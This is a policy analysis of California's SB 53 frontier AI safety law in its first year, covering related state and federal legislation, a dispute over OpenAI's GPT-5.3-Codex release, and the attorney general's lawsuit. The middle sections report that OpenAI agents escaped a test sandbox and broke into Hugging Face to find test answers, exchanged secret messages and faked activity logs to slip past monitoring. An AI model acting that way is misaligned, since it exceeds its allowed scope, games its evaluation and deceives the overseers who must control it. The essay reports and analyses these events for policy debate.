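The Illinois law is better evidence. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026, and *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that legislators modeled it on the California and New York laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says the three laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement. But Illinois also requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits, which advocates had failed to get in the other two states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists another advance, stronger whistleblower rules that include an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates. SB 53 already has such a channel, so the audit is the main addition.

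SB 53 very likely made the Illinois law easier to write and to pass. SB 53 as signed has no audit clause, so the one in the Illinois law must have come from somewhere else, and the obvious source is the advocates who had wanted one in California.

The template can also limit how strict later laws are. MultiState reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared framework as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". A year earlier, the company had wanted California to defer to rules set elsewhere.

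Singer, Bateman and colleagues write in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that SB 53 inspired the New York and Illinois frameworks, and they call it "a critical first step". Their coauthor Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the working group behind the law's approach, so their assessment is not neutral. John Bailey, who is further outside the safety movement, reached a similar view in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He called mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Someone who accepts that reason might well want the law to require only transparency for a long time.

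California returned to auditing in 2026 with two new laws, AB 1405 and SB 813. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes how they set up a state-recognized system of AI auditing and independent verification organizations. This system does not require frontier developers to hire an auditor, but it may help build the auditing industry that legislators thought too young in 2025. Connecticut and Virginia enacted such laws first, so SB 53 is unlikely to have prompted California's.

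Newsom also signed SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots and lets harmed children sue. He will evidently accept audits and new liability for AI companies when the harm is familiar enough.

In Congress the early signs were bad for SB 53. A bipartisan draft in June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December that had changed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three federal bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. All three would set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, so each goes beyond anything in SB 53:

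- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.
- The MONITOR Act would require a license before release and rely on independent organizations for verification.
- The FRONTIER Act would also use independent verifiers, but it would set no binding federal safety standards.

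None of these is law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

It is hard to credit SB 53 with these bills, because it left out testing, licensing and liability. California did help to create a consensus on published safety frameworks, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes as emerging. The White House actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, but has since moved towards outside checks on its own. Hashim and colleagues report that one of its bodies, the SI Force, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. They also describe the MONITOR Act's licensing as, in effect, a formal version of what the Trump administration already does.

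On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups wrote to Senate leaders to demand binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. The signatories included Encode, the Center for AI Safety's political arm, and Economic Security Project Action, a group linked to another of SB 53's sponsors. The groups based their demand on that summer's incidents involving AI agents and on the accounts of several whistleblowers, and did not mention SB 53.

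The signatories wanted to go beyond transparency, as would be expected of people who supported SB 53 as a first step. But they also told the Senate that neither the public nor lawmakers had any meaningful insight into what the models could do or whether companies were keeping their own safety commitments. They were lobbying for a stronger law and had a strong incentive to describe the situation as bleak. Even so, SB 53 had been in force for more than eight months, and its sponsors had promised that it would provide that insight.

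## What the law's first year showed

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect in January 2026, a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking it.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards in case the model deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project, which had supported SB 53, said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

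The two sides disagree about whether high cybersecurity risk triggers the safeguards by itself. In the safety report it published with the model, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards apply only when the risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous", said the safety report had clarified it, and said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

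Even on OpenAI's reading, someone has to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex has long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it does not, based on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement, but conceded that it has no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. An auditor with access to the full test results might have settled the question, but SB 53 does not require one.

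Attorney General Rob Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported a week later that Bonta said he was building an AI accountability program, but the case he was then pursuing concerned sexualized images from xAI's chatbot. No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public since.

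The episode partly supports the sponsors' case for the law. A small group compared two public documents and made a specific accusation. OpenAI could have ignored such an accusation before 2026, but now it had to defend itself because it might owe a penalty.

A company that writes its own rules can explain afterwards what it meant by them. SB 1047 would have required protocols that outsiders could check, so serious ambiguity could itself have been a violation. SB 53 has no such requirement, and OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by narrowing its framework before the release. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

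### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. They were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had given them.

At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The statute, as AGORA reproduces it, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

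- **Stolen or altered weights.** "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights counts if it "results in death or bodily injury". The agents broke into another company's systems, and nobody has reported any injuries, so this does not apply.
- **Catastrophic harm.** "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" counts. The attack was the right kind of event, since it was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight by models that had evaded their developer's control. But it came nowhere near 50 deaths or serious injuries, and nobody has reported anything like $1 billion in damage.
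- **Loss of control.** "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" counts. OpenAI did lose control, but again without injuries.
- **Deception.** An incident also counts if a frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. Tests meant to provoke such deception do not count, and the deception must be of a kind that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

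Whether the deception clause applies is a much closer question than Snow's answer suggests. METR, a nonprofit that investigated the attack, found that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring. The clause excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore reads the exclusion too broadly when it states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. KQED itself points out that the models had instructions to hack but not to leave the test environment.

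The remaining question is whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. There is a good argument that it did, because hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack on an outside company and covered some of their tracks. A lawyer for OpenAI could answer that breaking into a software repository to cheat on a test falls far short of killing 50 people. Snow spoke before METR published its findings in late August, but Cal OES kept its position afterwards, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

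Legislators had made this outcome more likely. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded in September 2025 that the final amendments had limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. The same amendments exempted companies' assessments of internal-use risks from public disclosure. The attack came from internal testing, so any assessment of that danger that OpenAI sent to the state is confidential.

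### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

SB 1047 would have required a report of any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways, according to the text in AGORA. The Hugging Face attack fits two of them. One is a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", and OpenAI had not asked its models to attack anybody outside the test. The other is a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls", which describes an escape from a test environment fairly well. The remaining two, the theft or escape of a model's weights and the unauthorized use of a model to cause critical harm, do not seem to have happened.

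OpenAI would have found it hard to sustain an argument that the attack revealed a danger without increasing it, because capable hacking models were loose on the internet with their usual safety filters switched off. SB 1047's definition of critical harm included $500 million of damage from a model committing serious crimes with limited human oversight, and the chance of that was surely higher during the attack than before it. The definition didn't require injury or exempt evaluations. So the attack would very probably have been reportable, provided the models had cost enough to train for the bill to cover them.

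OpenAI would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about the incident once it knew, or had enough facts to reasonably believe, that the incident had occurred. The company says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, although it has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May.

An official report of this attack might have told the state little that it did not soon learn anyway. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted its role within days. The reporting rule would have mattered more for incidents that nobody disclosed. Mission Local cites a September Reuters report that tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, an incident the company had not made public.

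Scott Wiener's public position shifted over the summer. In July he told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was a strong, meaningful bill that Newsom would sign, though he did not consider the work finished. In September he told Mission Local, "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047", because that bill would have given the state several ways to act. He added that people who had dismissed such warnings as science fiction were wrong.

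Wiener's claim holds up for reporting, but SB 1047 might not have prevented the attack. Its ban on using dangerous models did not apply to training or reasonable evaluation, and OpenAI was running an evaluation. The bill's other duties would have applied, including requirements that developers be able to shut models down promptly and take reasonable care to keep them from posing unreasonable risks. Calvin argued that SB 1047 would have let the state begin setting up mandatory audits and would have required companies to do more to prevent a loss of control. But the audits were not due to start until 2026, so OpenAI's first might not have been finished by July.

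Other reactions were blunter. Calvin told KQED it was "pretty nuts" that OpenAI could not say how to stop its models from doing this again. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said that if a foreign state had done the same thing, people would call it "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage". Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, and a former OpenAI employee criticized Newsom's veto of SB 1047. The employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. All of this criticism is of Newsom's decision on SB 1047, and it doesn't imply that he should have rejected SB 53 too. Newsom's office replied that he had signed SB 53 and that it was designed to be updated.

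### The attorney general's lawsuit

Bonta opened a formal investigation of the attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in mid-November. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies.

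The complaint's caption cites California's much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53. SB 53 could still be relevant, because unfair competition law also covers business practices that violate other statutes.

Bonta is using the older laws to ask a court to make OpenAI change how it works, whereas the only remedy SB 53 itself gives the attorney general is a fine of up to $1 million per violation. SB 1047 would have let him seek such an order for a breach of its safety duties, without having to show that OpenAI had misled anyone or created a nuisance. The lawsuit supports one argument made in defence of SB 53, that existing law would still apply to a careless developer, but no court has yet ruled on whether it applies here.

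The state also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of these incidents may have been trivial, but the figure came out through the attorney general's investigation, not SB 53's reporting system. The attorney general says that even under subpoena, OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows of.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

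On 21 August 2026, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A year earlier, it had asked Newsom to let it satisfy California's rules by other means. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes two proposals. Companies would have to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information, and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

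Both proposals go beyond disclosure because a company would have to monitor its models whether or not it had promised to in its own framework. They also resemble SB 1047, which OpenAI's leaders opposed and which would have required cybersecurity protections before training began. Monitoring during evaluation is relevant to the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI did not realize what its agents were doing until the victim contacted it.

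The proposals would not necessarily make such an attack reportable. The legislature would have to change the definition of a critical safety incident to ensure that. It could, for example, drop the requirement that a developer's loss of control of a model cause death or injury.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons for its request. It said its new safeguards had required substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A legal mandate would impose similar costs on its rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around established companies, though he thought they might also be necessary. That advantage would be small if the new duties, like most of those in SB 53, applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, because startups below that line would have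 nothing extra to do.

### The computing threshold

All of these arguments depend on SB 53 covering the models in question. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, cast doubt on that in December 2026, when he wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

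SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If Kaplan's figures count training the same way, most of Anthropic's 2026 models are not frontier models under the law. Anthropic itself may well remain a frontier developer, because a company needs to have trained, or started to train, only one model above the line. But most of the duties apply model by model:

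- A developer must publish a transparency report only for a new or substantially modified frontier model.
- A safety framework has to cover only the company's frontier models.
- Incident reports are compulsory for frontier models and "encouraged, but not required" for others.
- The summaries of risks from internal use, and the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, also concern only frontier models.

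Under the whistleblower rules, a safety employee at a frontier developer can also report a catastrophic danger from a smaller model, because the rules refer to "foundation models", a category with no computing threshold. But a company that kept all its models below 10^26 operations would have no duties under SB 53, however capable the models were.

Companies can publish the same documents voluntarily, but the state might then be unable to penalize them for breaking promises about smaller models.

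SB 1047 would have had the same problem, since it used the same computing figure and also required a training cost of more than $100 million. A state agency would have updated the computing figure every year from 2027. The agency could have lowered that figure but not the cost requirement, so a powerful model that was cheap to train would generally still not have been covered. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them.

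Newsom's complaint that computing power is a poor guide to danger looks better in light of Kaplan's figures than it did in 2024.

Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computing power behind Anthropic's models have typically been too high. Outsiders may therefore think the law covers a model when it does not. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met SB 53's thresholds when it passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Mission Local took her to mean the thresholds for reporting incidents, but it is at least as plausible that she meant the computing threshold.

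### What the law has made public

The Carnegie Endowment's assessment of SB 53, published in November 2026, is more hopeful. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in bad rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way out because it produces evidence for later laws. They say California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

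The Hugging Face attack shows how large the gap in incident reporting is. Singer and colleagues also consider some basic questions unresolved, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They write that the "trust but verify" approach lets government bodies check companies' claims. SB 53 gives those bodies few ways to do so.

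Several contributors to the report now work for organizations with a stake in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has moved to Anthropic; Dean Ball, who advised on the report, to OpenAI; and Michael Chen, one of its writers, to Cal OES. They worked on the report before moving.

SB 53 appears to have made few, if any, important facts about AI risk public in 2026. Its most visible products are safety frameworks and transparency reports, and the legislature acknowledged in the statute that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, though not consistently enough. But the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute showed how OpenAI interprets one of its own safety rules, and the risk of a penalty probably made the company explain itself more carefully.

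The year's most revealing information came from elsewhere, in METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They could investigate only because OpenAI let them in, and the company set limits. They could study only 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that without a systematic way to verify compliance, the state would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom's own verdict that the law "does a little, not enough".

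SB 53 may have produced more than the public can see, because incident reports and assessments of internal risks go to Cal OES in confidence. The first yearly summaries of incident and whistleblower reports are due from January 2027. The incident summary will cover only critical safety incidents, so the attack on Hugging Face may not appear in it.
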